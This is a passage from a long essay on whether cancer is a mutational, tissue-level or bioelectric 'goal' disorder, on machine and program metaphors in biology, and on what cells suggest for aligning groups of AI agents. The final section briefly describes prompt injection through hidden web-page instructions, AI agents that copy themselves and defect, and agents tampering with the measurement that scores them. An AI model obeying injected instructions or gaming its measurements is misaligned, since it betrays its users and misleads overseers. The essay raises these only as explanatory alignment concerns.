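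In 2004, Konrad Hochedlinger, Rudolf Jaenisch and others ran a harder test. They put the nuclei of mouse melanoma cells into eggs and made embryonic stem cells from the resulting embryos. These stem cells could form many normal tissues, so the melanoma's mutations didn't prevent normal development. But the mice that grew from them got cancer sooner and more often than mice of the strain the melanoma came from. The embryo could reset the cells' behavior, but the cells still carried mutations that made cancer more likely.

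Adult tissue can restrain cancer cells too. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which liver cancer cells formed a tumor when injected into the liver in a clump. When the same number were injected into the spleen, they scattered through the liver as single cells, settled among healthy cells and behaved like them.

To test the role of the stroma, Soto and Sonnenschein's group removed the epithelium from rats' mammary glands and later put epithelial cells back. Tumors formed only if the researchers had exposed the stroma to a carcinogen, and exposing the epithelial cells made no difference. Mutations in *Ha-ras-1*, the gene that others had blamed, were missing from some tumors and present in some glands that had received no carcinogen.

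This experiment shows that the surrounding tissue can determine whether cancer develops, and that one suspected mutation wasn't the cause. But it leaves thousands of other genes unexamined. Damaged stroma might also promote the growth of cells that already had driver mutations, and Martincorena's group has shown that such cells can be common. If someone repeated the experiment, sequenced the tumors' whole genomes and found no drivers, tissue organization field theory would have much stronger support.

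### Tumors in flies without driver mutations

Parreno, Loubiere and colleagues (2024) looked at whole genomes in *Transient loss of Polycomb components induces an epigenetic cancer fate*. Polycomb proteins keep certain developmental genes switched off. The researchers bred fruit flies in which 24 hours at 29°C removed one of these proteins from the eye disc, the larval tissue that becomes an eye. The protein returned within 48 hours of cooling, but all the discs still became tumors. Removing the product of a gene that eye development doesn't need did not cause tumors.

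Parreno and colleagues sequenced 12 tumors and 4 normal samples. Seven of the tumors had fewer small mutations than at least one normal sample. About 93 percent of the mutations were too rare within their sample to explain a tumor that involved the whole disc, and none of the more common ones occurred in all 12 tumors. Abnormal DNA copying also appeared throughout the tissue within a day, which is too fast for each cell to have acquired its own driver mutation.

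The brief loss of silencing seems to have turned on a set of growth genes that then kept one another on. Blocking either of two proteins in this loop reduced the tumors' growth. This is a move from one attractor to another, which is also the simplest explanation of Levin's two-headed flatworms.

The result refutes the claim that every tumor needs a driver mutation, at least in flies. It also poses a problem for tissue organization field theory, because pieces of the tumors kept growing through more than ten rounds of transplantation into healthy adult flies. Soto and Sonnenschein could reply that the researchers transplanted the pieces into the abdomen, where eye cells have no normal neighbors to restrain them. The tumors took hold more often with each round, so selection may have been acting on them by then. Parreno and colleagues allow that later changes, genetic or not, made the tumors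 more aggressive.

*A tumor-suppressive role of the PRC1 Polycomb epigenetic complex* (2026) reports that losing silencing for 24 or 48 hours also produces tumors in the adult fly gut. This matters because *Cancer can be a purely epigenetic disorder*, a commentary on the original experiment, suggests that the effect depended partly on how immature the larval cells were. Mutations may still contribute when the loss lasts longer. In *Sustained inactivation of the Polycomb PRC1 complex induces DNA repair defects* (2024), Rawal, Loubiere and colleagues found that prolonged loss makes the genome unstable, whereas tumors from a 24-hour loss repair their DNA well.

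It is unclear how often human cancers start this way. *Environmental epimutagens, epigenetic memory, and cancer latency* (2026) points to one type of ependymoma, a childhood brain tumor with very few mutations but a distinctive pattern of gene silencing. Nobody has watched this tumor begin after a temporary disturbance. According to *Evidence of Epigenetic Oncogenesis*, even observing the first stages of a mutation-free cancer in mice is still extremely difficult.

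### Answers to the call to drop the mutation theory

Huang and colleagues would replace the mutation theory with a combination of tissue organization and "cancer attractors". A cell's genes regulate one another, forming a network with many more stable patterns of activity than healthy cells use. On this view, cancer is an accidental move into one of the unused patterns. They accept that a mutation can lower the barrier to such a move, and that in this "convoluted sense" mutations can cause cancer. But if a mutation makes the move a hundred times more likely, most people would call it a cause, as they say that smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it.

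The 2025 editorial *Paradigm Lost* also criticizes molecular biology for delivering far less medical progress than it promised. Maimets (2025), in *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology*, argues that the mutation theory fails to explain many findings and that 50 years of research have brought no major breakthrough in treatment. Imatinib is a fairly clear counterexample to the claim about treatment. Slow progress is also poor evidence against a theory of what causes a disease. Biologists identified the mutation behind sickle cell disease in the 1950s, but regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for it only in 2023.

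*Origin of cancer* (2026) takes a middle position, which seems the most reasonable. It credits the mutation theory with explaining essential aspects of cancer and leading to important treatments, but treats it as a generalization that holds in many but not all cases.

### Voltage and tumor-like growths in tadpoles

Levin's account needs evidence that electrical signals, and not just tissue in general, can control cancer. Cancer cells tend to have unusual voltages. According to Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer*, cancer cells are usually at about −10 to −50 millivolts, compared with about −50 to −90 millivolts for mature or resting cells.

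In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, Chernet and Levin (2014) tested whether cell voltage affects tumor formation. They injected frog embryos with RNA for cancer-promoting genes, which causes up to half of the embryos to develop acidic, oxygen-poor growths that resemble tumors and attract immune cells. In some embryos they also injected RNA for a potassium channel into a distant cell, which made that cell's descendants more negative inside. This reduced the number of embryos with growths by 35 or 39 percent for one cancer gene (the paper gives both figures) and by 29 percent for another. If half of the embryos would otherwise have had growths, a 35 percent reduction leaves about a third with them.

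The cancer-promoting protein was still present in embryos without growths, so the treatment hadn't worked by removing it. Putting embryos in a high-chloride solution, which also makes cells more negative, reduced growths from *KRAS* by 31 to 38 percent across experiments. Adding a working chloride channel raised the reduction to 44 percent, while adding a broken version eliminated the reduction. This is a good control because both groups were injected and differed only in whether the channel worked.

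Voltage can also start cancer-like behavior. When Levin's group made certain cells in tadpoles less negative, pigment cells elsewhere multiplied, changed shape and invaded blood vessels, without any carcinogen or DNA damage. *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, a later paper, reports that light-controlled channels removed growths that had already formed.

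These experiments support the claim that surrounding and even distant tissue can control cancer. Chernet and Levin propose a chemical mechanism in which voltage changes how much butyrate, a substance that gut bacteria make, moves through cell membranes, and butyrate then affects enzymes that help switch genes off. A second proposed mechanism involves the cancer cell's own membrane. *Lipid Profiles of RAS Nanoclusters Regulate RAS Function* describes mutant KRAS proteins clustering together and signaling more when the membrane becomes less negative. Neither mechanism includes a step that compares the tissue with a target.

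The same change in voltage can also have different effects. *The Bioelectric Code* points out that making cells less negative in cut flatworms produced extra heads but no tumors. Desoyer and colleagues describe breast cancer cells that became more invasive when a drug made them more negative, the opposite of what the tadpole results would suggest.

### Connecting and disconnecting cells

Gap junctions provide a more direct test of Levin's account, and the evidence is mixed. Many tumor cells make fewer gap junction proteins than normal cells, and mice lacking one such protein developed 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumors. The account predicts both findings.

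But Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, got the opposite result in tadpoles. A small dye passed from the growths into normal tissue in all five embryos tested, so cells had become tumor-like while still connected. Blocking gap junctions on the side of the embryo opposite the cancer gene reduced the share of embryos with tumors by 15.8 percent, and blocking them on the same side reduced it by 6.6 percent. Adding gap junctions away from the tumor or throughout the body increased it by 6.4 to 11.4 percent.

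Chernet and colleagues call the result unexpected and suggest that the pattern of connections matters, since gap junctions can spread harmful signals as well as helpful ones. That is plausible. But if both connecting and disconnecting cells can promote cancer, Levin's account can fit either result unless he specifies beforehand which connections tie a cell to the organ's goal.

Glioblastoma, the deadliest common brain cancer in adults, is a harder case for Levin's account. *Phase I/II trial of meclofenamate in progressive MGMT-methylated glioblastoma* describes how its cells connect over long distances through thin tubes with gap junctions, and form synapses with neurons, which helps the tumor grow. These cells are malignant without being isolated. Levin could say that they have formed a new network with a tumor-sized goal, but he would then have to give up the claim that cancer cells revert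 to the goals of single cells.

### Whether cancer cells have goals of their own

Cancer cells have setpoints, such as one for acidity, but so do healthy cells. Levin's account adds something only if healthy cells also serve an organ-sized goal that cancer cells have lost. The best evidence for goals of that size comes from the flatworm experiments, and it is far from conclusive. Cancer can't provide that evidence, because a cell that stops cooperating looks the same whether it has lost a goal or escaped a restraint. Soto and Sonnenschein's theory, which doesn't refer to goals, also predicts that a cell freed from its neighbors will divide and move.

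| Result | Claim it supports | Explanation without goals |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-resistance mutations spread during treatment | Cancer cells evolve by selection | Resistant cells survive and divide |
| Scattered liver cancer cells behave normally | Surrounding tissue controls cancer | Contact with healthy cells changes which genes are active |
| Distant voltage changes suppress growths | Surrounding tissue controls cancer | Butyrate changes gene activity |
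| Brief loss of silencing causes fly tumors | Neither; a change in gene activity can start a tumor | Growth genes keep one another on |

To try to separate the accounts, researchers could hold cancer cells at a healthy voltage without connecting them to their neighbors, and compare them with connected cells at the same voltage. If both groups behaved normally, the connection wouldn't matter. If only the connected cells did, Levin would have better evidence that something passing between the cells matters. He would still have to show that it was a goal, for example by changing the organ's supposed setpoint and finding that the connected cells built the new shape.

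On the evolutionary account, cancers can also acquire goals through selection, so a lineage that has evolved resistance to a drug has acquired the goal of surviving it. The clearest example of a cancer with evolved goals is a venereal tumor of dogs, whose cells all descend from one dog and have passed from animal to animal for thousands of years. The tumor lives much like a parasite, and biologists could reasonably describe its goals as they would a parasite's. Most cancers have far less time to adapt because they die with their host.

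Researchers' views on whether cells are agents don't predict their views on cancer. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) grant that cells have a minimal form of agency, but their theory of cancer doesn't depend on it. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues are open to real agency in living things but write that "no cell in an animal is an independent agent at any stage". They consider cancer useful for studying how agency changes when cells leave a group.

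### Electrical treatments in patients

In *The Bioelectric Basis of Morphogenetic Intelligence*, a 2024 talk at the US National Institutes of Health, Levin presented the electrical normalization of tumors as a roadmap for medicine. But Desoyer and colleagues report that nearly all treatments aimed at cell voltage have not moved beyond tests in laboratory cells and animals.

The exception is tumor-treating fields, which patients receive through electrodes on the skin. In a trial of 695 people with glioblastoma, those who got the fields with chemotherapy lived a median of 20.9 months, compared with 16 months on chemotherapy alone. The fields alternate about 200,000 times a second and seem to interfere with dividing cells. They may also affect cell voltage, but they aren't designed to restore a tissue's normal voltage pattern, so their success is little evidence for or against Levin's account.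 The same is true of a radiofrequency device that works through a calcium channel and that, according to Physics World, doctors have tried on two glioblastoma patients.

Voltage might also help doctors find tumors early, but so far it isn't accurate enough. In tadpoles, abnormal voltage appeared at 48 percent of the sites where growths would form and was absent from 81 percent of the others. If a test this accurate were used on 1,000 patches of human tissue, ten of them cancerous, it would flag about 193 patches, and only about five of those would be cancerous.

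The trial closest to Levin's theory uses a drug meant to disconnect cells. The drug, meclofenamate, is an anti-inflammatory that also blocks gap junctions. *Intrinsic and Microenvironmental Drivers of Glioblastoma Invasion* reports that adding it to chemotherapy shrank glioblastomas in mice. The trial, in Germany, is testing the combination in people whose glioblastoma has returned. CTIS's *Phase I/II trial of meclofenamate in progressive MGMT-methylated glioblastoma* lists it as recruiting, with 72 participants planned.

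## How machine, program and agent metaphors steered biology

Biologists often compare living things to the latest machine. In the seventeenth century, Descartes compared animals to machines such as clocks. Newman recounts that people compared the brain to a telephone switchboard in the 1920s and to a computer a few decades later. He likens this habit to Albrecht Dürer's 1515 woodcut of a rhinoceros. Working from a written description, Dürer drew the animal in a suit of armor.

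Levin would rather compare cells to agents, partly because he thinks this leads to discoveries. Earlier metaphors provide evidence about whether a comparison can do that. If a metaphor steers research, the people who used it should have tried experiments or drawn conclusions that others with the same tools did not.

### Purpose as feedback

The idea that a machine can have a purpose owes much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to a wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The paper classifies behavior by an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring what the object is made of. A clock has no purpose in the paper's sense, although its maker had one, because its hands don't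 move toward any final position. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does have a purpose, because signals from the ship correct its course. The paper calls such behavior "teleological", meaning only that negative feedback controls it.

The comparison suggested a medical hypothesis. If a machine's corrections are too strong, it overshoots, corrects too far the other way, and swings more and more widely. People with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, do something similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in voluntary movement. Neuroscientists still think it helps to correct movements, although many now put more emphasis on prediction. The machine metaphor led researchers to a good question by predicting a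 particular kind of failure.

The machine metaphor was less helpful in explaining whose purpose the feedback serves. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, objects that a machine gets its purpose from the people who make and use it, so a theory modeled on machines leaves out the agent. The 1943 paper also has an ambiguity that reappears decades later in Levin's work. It defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", which makes purpose a matter of interpretation, but it also calls the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact".

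### Teleonomy and the turtle

When Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomy" in 1958, he complained that biologists would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. Dresow and Love explain that biologists were careful because they didn't want to be mistaken for vitalists such as the embryologist Hans Driesch, who had explained development by a purposive agency called entelechy. According to Nahas, Pittendrigh distinguished describing behavior by its goal from explaining it by that goal. A biologist could then say that the turtle came ashore to lay eggs without implying that the future eggs caused it to come ashore.

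Ernst Mayr, George Williams and Jacques Monod all adopted the word "teleonomy". In 1974 Mayr narrowed it to mean a process that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". His definition turned a way of describing animal behavior into a claim about what is inside the animal.

The word "teleonomy" changed what biologists felt free to write, but it is hard to name an experiment that anyone ran because of it. Biologists could have studied turtles just as well without the word. Dresow and Love call it a product of mid-century "teleophobia", so they agree with Levin that biologists were afraid of goal language, but they don't show that this fear prevented any discoveries.

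### The genetic program

Mayr's program came from a comparison he published in 1961, the same year the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod published it in a separate paper. Peluffo (2015), in *The “Genetic Program”*, points out that neither paper contains the exact phrase "genetic program" or mentions the other.

Jacob and Monod had worked out how *E. coli* switches genes on and off, and they thought something similar might explain how nerve cells and liver cells can differ although they carry the same DNA. They suggested that the genome contains "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis" as well as blueprints for individual proteins. Mayr used the idea of a program to separate two questions about, for example, a migrating bird: how its program responds to the season, and why natural selection produced that program, perhaps because birds that stayed for the winter starved.

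The program metaphor helped biologists ask questions about development, but it didn't lead to the discovery of gene regulation. Jacob and Monod introduced the metaphor in a short speculative passage at the end of a long review of experiments they had already done. In 1959 Monod had dictated a book with much the same content without using the word "program". But he titled it *Cybernétique enzymatique*, so the older feedback metaphor may have helped with the discovery.

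The program metaphor had more influence on later work. Nicholson (2014), in *The machine conception of the organism in development and evolution*, says that it became central to how biologists organized developmental research in the 1960s and 1970s. Sydney Brenner, for instance, chose to study the tiny worm *C. elegans*, hoping to find the logical structure of the computations behind its development and behavior. Research on the worm produced a complete record of its cell divisions, which is just as useful to biologists who doubt that the worm computes anything.

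The program metaphor also made purpose respectable. Jacob wrote that it gave biologists' secret relationship with teleology "a legal status". In 1991 Mayr wrote to him that most of what the vitalists had said made good sense if you replaced words like "entelechy" with "genetic program". Mayr meant this as praise for the vitalists, but if the terms are so easily swapped, "genetic program" may explain no more than "entelechy" until someone supplies the mechanism. In a 1979 television interview, Jacob admitted that biologists had "simply no idea" how the program makes cells differ from one another.

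### What the program metaphor hid

*Out of date*, an essay on genetics and the British novel, describes the historian Lily Kay's argument that biologists' talk of codes and information came from cybernetics, computing and the military technology of the Second World War and the Cold War, rather than from discoveries in genetics. Those origins don't make the metaphor a bad one, but they suggest that biologists adopted it partly because it was in fashion.

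The historian and philosopher Evelyn Fox Keller pointed out that one could just as well call the cell the program and DNA the data. Keller (2015), in *Cognitive functions of metaphor in the natural sciences*, describes the genome as "an exquisitely sensitive reactive system", which adjusts protein production to signals from its surroundings. *Biophysics and systems biology* similarly calls DNA a database, because much of the logic of living systems lies outside it. In many turtles, for example, nest temperature determines whether an egg becomes male or female, so you couldn't tell a hatchling's sex from its DNA.

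Nicholson thinks the program metaphor is incoherent as well as incomplete. A computer has to exist before it can run a program, but an embryo would have to run the program that is still building it. A defender can reply that the egg starts with working machinery from the mother. This resolves the paradox, but the defender then has to concede that DNA doesn't contain everything needed to build the animal.

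Nicholson also argues that a program follows the same steps every time, whereas embryos reach the same form by different steps. The philosopher Brett Calcott complains that both sides say little about what a program is, and Nicholson's objection depends on the definition. A program can measure a result and repeat a step until the result is right, so it may follow different steps each time it runs. The objection therefore works against a fixed list of instructions, but not against a program that uses feedback.

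Nicholson's best example of misleading language concerns a fruit fly gene called *eyeless*. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched it on in unusual places, and eyes grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae. They called it a "master control gene", which encouraged people to conclude that a single gene directs the building of an eye. Nicholson says that "switch gene" would have described the result equally well, and that later work found that starting an eye takes several genes acting together.

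### Selfish genes and loyal bees

Bourrat and Barron regard the gene's-eye view, which Richard Dawkins popularized in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), as a successful use of as-if agency. A biologist imagines a gene as an agent trying to increase its number of copies and asks what it would do. The answer often comes from a formula that William Hamilton published in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help a relative tends to spread if

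*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is how closely related they are. Nothing in the formula is trying to do anything, so a biologist can drop the agent and keep the prediction.

Talk of purpose has also misled biologists. Thinking of worker honeybees as the queen's servants seemed to explain why the workers rarely reproduce, but it hid conflicts inside the hive. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which become males. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. If the queen has mated with *n* males that fathered equal numbers of workers, her average relatedness to other workers' sons is

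0.125 + 0.25 / *n*

Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is about 0.15 or less. She should therefore pass on more copies of her genes if she destroys other workers' eggs and spares the queen's. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher put worker-laid and queen-laid male eggs into hives, and the workers removed nearly all the worker-laid eggs within a day while leaving many of the queen-laid ones. Workers also have some control over the queen, since they build the cells that determine whether she lays male or female eggs, and they raise her replacement.

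The other error was to explain behavior as serving the good of the species. In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their breeding so that the group doesn't run out of food. But suppose restrained birds each leave two surviving offspring, and 1 percent of the population inherits a tendency to leave three. After ten generations, the unrestrained birds would make up about 37 percent of the population. John Maynard Smith showed in 1964 that selection between groups could outweigh this advantage only under restrictive conditions.

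Animals may also have small families because they can't feed more young. When Christopher Perrins added chicks to swifts' nests to make broods of four, fewer young survived from these nests than from broods of three. Biologists have since revived some forms of group selection, but they now have to show that the benefit to the group outweighs the harm to the individual.

Biologists corrected both errors without giving up goal language. They asked whose reproduction a behavior would benefit, and by how much, and then counted eggs and chicks to check their answers. Comparing cells to agents could work the same way if it produced numerical predictions that measurements could prove wrong.

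### Whether living things are machines

Nicholson says a machine serves its maker or user, whereas an organism acts to maintain itself. A machine's parts also exist before the machine does, while an organism's parts produce and repair one another. He accepts that comparing organisms to machines has helped biologists study anatomy, but he thinks the comparison is inadequate as a theory of life and now holds back research.

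In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin thinks the question of whether living things are machines has no single answer. As on his persuadability scale, the right label is whichever one helps you deal with the system, so an orthopedic surgeon should treat your body as a machine but a psychotherapist shouldn't. He also complains that people who deny that organisms are machines rarely define "machine", and asks why engineers couldn't someday build one with the features those people consider special to life.

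This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks only evolution can produce such features. It is less effective against Nicholson, who defines what he means by a machine. If engineers built something that maintained and repaired itself for its own benefit, he could say they had built an organism. By his distinction, a thermostat's setpoint serves the people in the house, while a setpoint in flatworm tissue would presumably serve the worm.

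Levin's pragmatism is less evident in his work with the evolutionary theorist Richard Watson. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, they reject both mindless mechanism and a sharp division between machines and minds. They describe their approach as pragmatic, but their hypothesis is that life and mind are "fundamentally the same problem". That sounds like a claim about what living things are, which could be false even if it is useful.

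### Whether goal language led to discoveries

The strongest defense of Levin's language is that it led to experiments others would not have tried. Levin and Resnik accept that molecular biology is consistent with everything Levin's laboratory has found. But they say knowing what the molecules do "was not sufficient to discover" it, and that the discoveries came from applying ideas about minds to cells. They are right that explaining a result afterward is easier than finding it.

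However, researchers who used the ordinary vocabulary of genes and electric currents have achieved similar results. In 1999 Robert Chow and colleagues gave clawed frogs extra eyes by injecting embryos with RNA for *Pax6*, the vertebrate counterpart of *eyeless*. Four years later Michael Zuber and colleagues used a mixture of eye genes to produce eyes outside the nervous system. In 2008 several laboratories made two-headed flatworms by silencing the gene for beta-catenin, a signaling protein. In 1977 Richard Borgens and colleagues used small electric currents to make adult frogs partly regrow amputated forelimbs.

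| Result | How others got it | What Levin's laboratory added |
|---|---|---|
| Extra eyes in frogs | Eye genes | A change in voltage can start an eye |
| Two-headed flatworms | Silencing beta-catenin | Worms that look normal can grow two heads when cut again weeks later |
| Partial regrowth of frog limbs | Electric currents | One day of drug treatment can be enough |

The flatworm result is the best candidate for a discovery that depended on goal language. Someone who thinks of tissue as storing a plan has a reason to cut a normal-looking worm again and see what grows back. But the result seems to have surprised Durant and colleagues, who had at first thought those worms were unaffected. And an engineer who thought of the tissue as a switch might also have wondered whether it had stayed flipped.

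Testing the opposite metaphor, that of a machine, can also produce surprises. In the 1880s Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo and got half an embryo, as you might expect if an embryo were a machine with its parts already assigned. Driesch, who was not yet a vitalist, expected the same when he separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos in 1891. Instead, each cell grew into a small but complete larva, which is one of the most goal-like results in the history of embryology.

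Levin's laboratory also differs from most others in using voltage-sensitive dyes and drugs that act on ion channels. These tools might have led to the same discoveries whatever the researchers thought about goals. There is also no public count of failed ideas. If researchers using goal language got four striking results from 40 attempts and those using other approaches got ten from 100, the success rates would be the same, even though a review article could describe only the four.

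A fair comparison would give two groups the same equipment and budget. One group would plan experiments by asking what the tissue is trying to build, and the other by asking what circuits and stable states it has. Both would register their plans in advance. Researchers could then run the experiments that appeared on only one group's list, and judges who didn't know which list each came from could rate the results. This trial could show within a few years whether goal language makes people think of different experiments and whether those experiments produce useful results, although Levin and Resnik say that the fruitfulness of a framework becomes clear only over decades.

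### Useful or true

Even if goal language proved more useful than the other metaphors, that wouldn't show that tissues have goals. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on a steam engine's efficiency while treating heat as a fluid that flows from hot to cold. Heat isn't a fluid, but his limit still holds because it depends on the temperatures, not on what heat is. Similarly, the flatworm experiments could have succeeded because a brief treatment can leave a lasting electrical change in tissue, whether or not that change represents a goal.

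Some metaphors turn into facts that anyone can check, though Levin writes that "all we have are metaphors, some better than others". Peluffo notes that biologists still argue about the genetic program but not about the genetic code, although both terms began as comparisons. By 1966 biologists had a complete table of what each of the code's 64 three-letter combinations stands for, so anyone who knew a gene's sequence could predict the protein. Nobody has produced a table like that for the genetic program. The equivalent for flatworms would be a list of voltage patterns and the anatomy each one leads to.

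## Which lessons for aligning AI collectives need cells to have goals

In a human body, trillions of cells work together for decades. Some researchers think groups of AI systems could learn to cooperate with one another and with people in a similar way. AI alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend, or at least not to harm people. Aligning a group is harder than aligning a single system, because a group can cause harm that none of its members intended.

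### Proposals that take the body as a model

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, including Levin, define stress as the gap between a system's present state and its best one. They define "care" as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to notice and relieve it. On this view, a system grows more intelligent as it responds to more kinds of stress, including the stress of others. Their ideal is the Bodhisattva, who in Buddhism vows to work for the good of all sentient beings, and they suggest this vow as a design principle for AI.

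In *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) treat misaligned AI as what economists call an externality, a cost that someone imposes on others without their agreement. They compare it to cancer, which Levin attributes to cells becoming disconnected from the signals that coordinate the body. Cancer cells, they write, "are not more selfish than normal cells, they just have smaller selves". They therefore propose connecting AI systems to signals, such as prices, that make each system respond to its effects on others.

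Softmax, a San Francisco company, calls its approach "organic alignment". Its *Align to flourish* says that liver cells and muscle cells do different things from day to day, but more fundamentally "share a goal of the organism's flourishing". The company's chief executive, Emmett Shear, applies the same principles to ant colonies and human teams. In an interview quoted in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on "Organic Alignment"*, he said that members of such groups "find their role in a greater whole" and keep their own identities. Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. It thinks obedience works until the person or the rules are wrong, and that this becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter.

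Softmax had ten people when it launched in 2025, and its *Who we are* now lists 23 founders and staff. Adam Goldstein, a co-founder who came from Levin's laboratory, has moved to the board. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists three essays from 2026, including one on teaching AI to "supercooperate", and a developer kit for building what the company calls coworlds. The field is still small. *Aligning what?*, part of Shallow Review's survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time people work on it. Softmax alone lists more people than that, although some are designers and operations workers.

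Jan Kulveit leads a research group that studies systems made up of both humans and AIs (Filan 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). In *Hierarchical Agency*, he calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, as a company is made of employees. The theory should describe the company and the employee with the same kind of mathematical object and allow them to have different beliefs and goals. Kulveit hopes it would do for such systems what game theory did for conflict and cooperation.

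These groups draw incompatible lessons from the body's cells. Softmax says all alignment between individuals depends on shared fundamental goals. Lyons and colleagues say that alignment has nothing to do with how well the agents' values match, and that parts can serve goals they are "entirely unaware" of.

### Five lessons, with and without goals

If a lesson still holds when restated without goal language, it doesn't depend on whether cells have goals. The table gives a first guess at what each lesson requires.

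| Lesson | The lesson without goal language | What it seems to need from cells |
|---|---|---|
| Police the group and remove defectors | Stop lineages that multiply at the others' expense | Mechanism and selection |
| Share signals, so that one part's trouble becomes everyone's | Let damage in one part change what the others do | Mechanism and selection |
| Set a target and leave the parts to reach it | Change the reference value of a feedback loop | A real setpoint |
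| Enlarge each part's goals to cover the whole | Make each part's behavior depend on the state of the whole | Something near the literal reading |
| Negotiate with the parts | Find the conditions under which each part does what the designer wants | Something near the literal reading |

### Policing and shared signals

The immune system kills infected cells and some cancer cells. It also kills many of its own developing T cells that react strongly to the body's tissues. T cells don't need to know what they are protecting for this to work. If a lineage of defecting cells grows 10 percent faster per generation than its neighbors, policing has to remove just over 9 percent of the lineage each generation to stop it from gaining on them. If policing removes 12 percent, the lineage's size relative to its neighbors falls to about 4 percent of its starting value after 100 generations. The calculation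 doesn't depend on whether the cells have goals, and it applies equally to AI agents that copy themselves.

Policing also leads to mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 agents are defecting, a test that catches 90 percent of defectors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others will remove 9 defectors and about 50 non-defectors. A body can easily replace 50 cells, but whether a company can do without 50 working agents depends on what they are doing.

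The lesson about shared signals comes from gap junctions. Doctor and colleagues point out that cells can't tell where the calcium they receive came from. When calcium spreads from an injured cell, neighboring cells react as if they had been injured too. A cell that harms its neighbor therefore soon experiences some of the effects itself.

Lyons and colleagues define stress as a system's distance from its goal, which seems to require goals, but the setpoints that nearly everyone accepts in cells, such as the one for acidity, would be enough. Even setpoints aren't necessary, since leaking calcium could change the behavior of a cell that had none.

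A designer can build the same arrangement into AI agents. Suppose five agents share a computer, and one of them can gain 3 points by a shortcut that costs each of the others 1 point. If the agent's training also counts the others' losses, multiplied by a weight *w*, the shortcut is worth

3 − 4*w*

and it stops paying once *w* is above 0.75. The designer still has to decide whose losses count. A different shortcut that harms only people outside the group would pay as well as before.

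Lyons and colleagues think prices already share stress among people. If your bread goes moldy and you buy another loaf, the price rises slightly and other shoppers buy a little less, as though your problem were theirs. In another of their examples, Alice's parties give her $10 worth of pleasure but cost Bob $20 worth of sleep. If Bob pays Alice $15 to stop, both are better off. But if Bob is just as miserable and has only $5, the parties go on. Prices pass on the stress of those who can pay, so if AI systems earned most of the money, prices would mostly reflect what AI systems wanted.

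The lack of labels can also be dangerous. Doctor and colleagues say that a cell can't tell a trace of its own past from one that came from a neighbor. Language models have a similar weakness. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, and a model that reads the page may obey the instruction as if it came from the user. AI agents therefore need messages that identify their sender, which gap junctions don't provide.

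### Steering by setpoint

Levin and others hope to avoid directing every cell by building an "anatomical compiler", which would translate a description of an organ into signals that get cells to build it. Lyons and colleagues propose an "alignment compiler" that would do something similar for society, including its AI systems.

If tissues have attractors but not goals, the lesson from biology is weaker. An experimenter could choose among the results a tissue can already produce, but couldn't specify a new one. So far, the flatworm experiments support only this weaker lesson. For AI, the equivalent would be looking for training or instructions that bring out good behavior a system is already capable of.

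Designers can justify the stronger lesson with a rat instead of a flatworm. Levin points out that when a rat learns to press a lever for food, the cells in its paw touch the lever and the cells in its gut absorb the food, but no single cell has both experiences. The trainer still succeeds by rewarding the whole rat. Most people accept that rats have goals, so the example works even if tissues have none.

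The parts don't need to hold the setpoint either. Lyons and colleagues describe a central bank that wants the economy's total output, measured in current prices, to grow by 5 percent. The bank offers contracts that gain value if growth is higher than that. If traders expect 6 percent, they buy, and each purchase prompts the bank to slow growth until traders expect 5 percent. The bank holds the setpoint, while the traders only want to make money. So this lesson needs a setpoint, which can be anywhere in the loop.

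Such a loop controls only what it measures. If you put a candle under a thermostat, the heater stays off while the rest of the room gets cold. AI agents with a target to meet may likewise find it easier to interfere with the measurement than to produce the result.

### Giving each part the goals of the whole

Doctor and colleagues propose a modest version of this lesson, in which an agent can start to care about others if the sensors that track its own state also track theirs. They add that goal-directedness requires only "a cybernetic kind of teleonomic functionality", which a thermostat has. An agent built this way would correct other agents' errors along with its own. In practice this repeats the lesson about shared signals, and it doesn't need literal goals.

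Softmax wants agents that serve the whole even when no signal prompts them to, as a nurse who cares about patients will notice a problem that no alarm covers. Without goal language, the lesson from cells no longer includes this kind of concern. But even if Levin is right about cells, they are poor evidence that parts can acquire it. On his account, a cancer cell loses the organ's goal when it loses contact with the network, which suggests that the goal belonged to the network and the cell never adopted it. Softmax's version therefore requires not only that tissues literally have goals but also that each cell holds the goal of the whole body, which nobody has shown.

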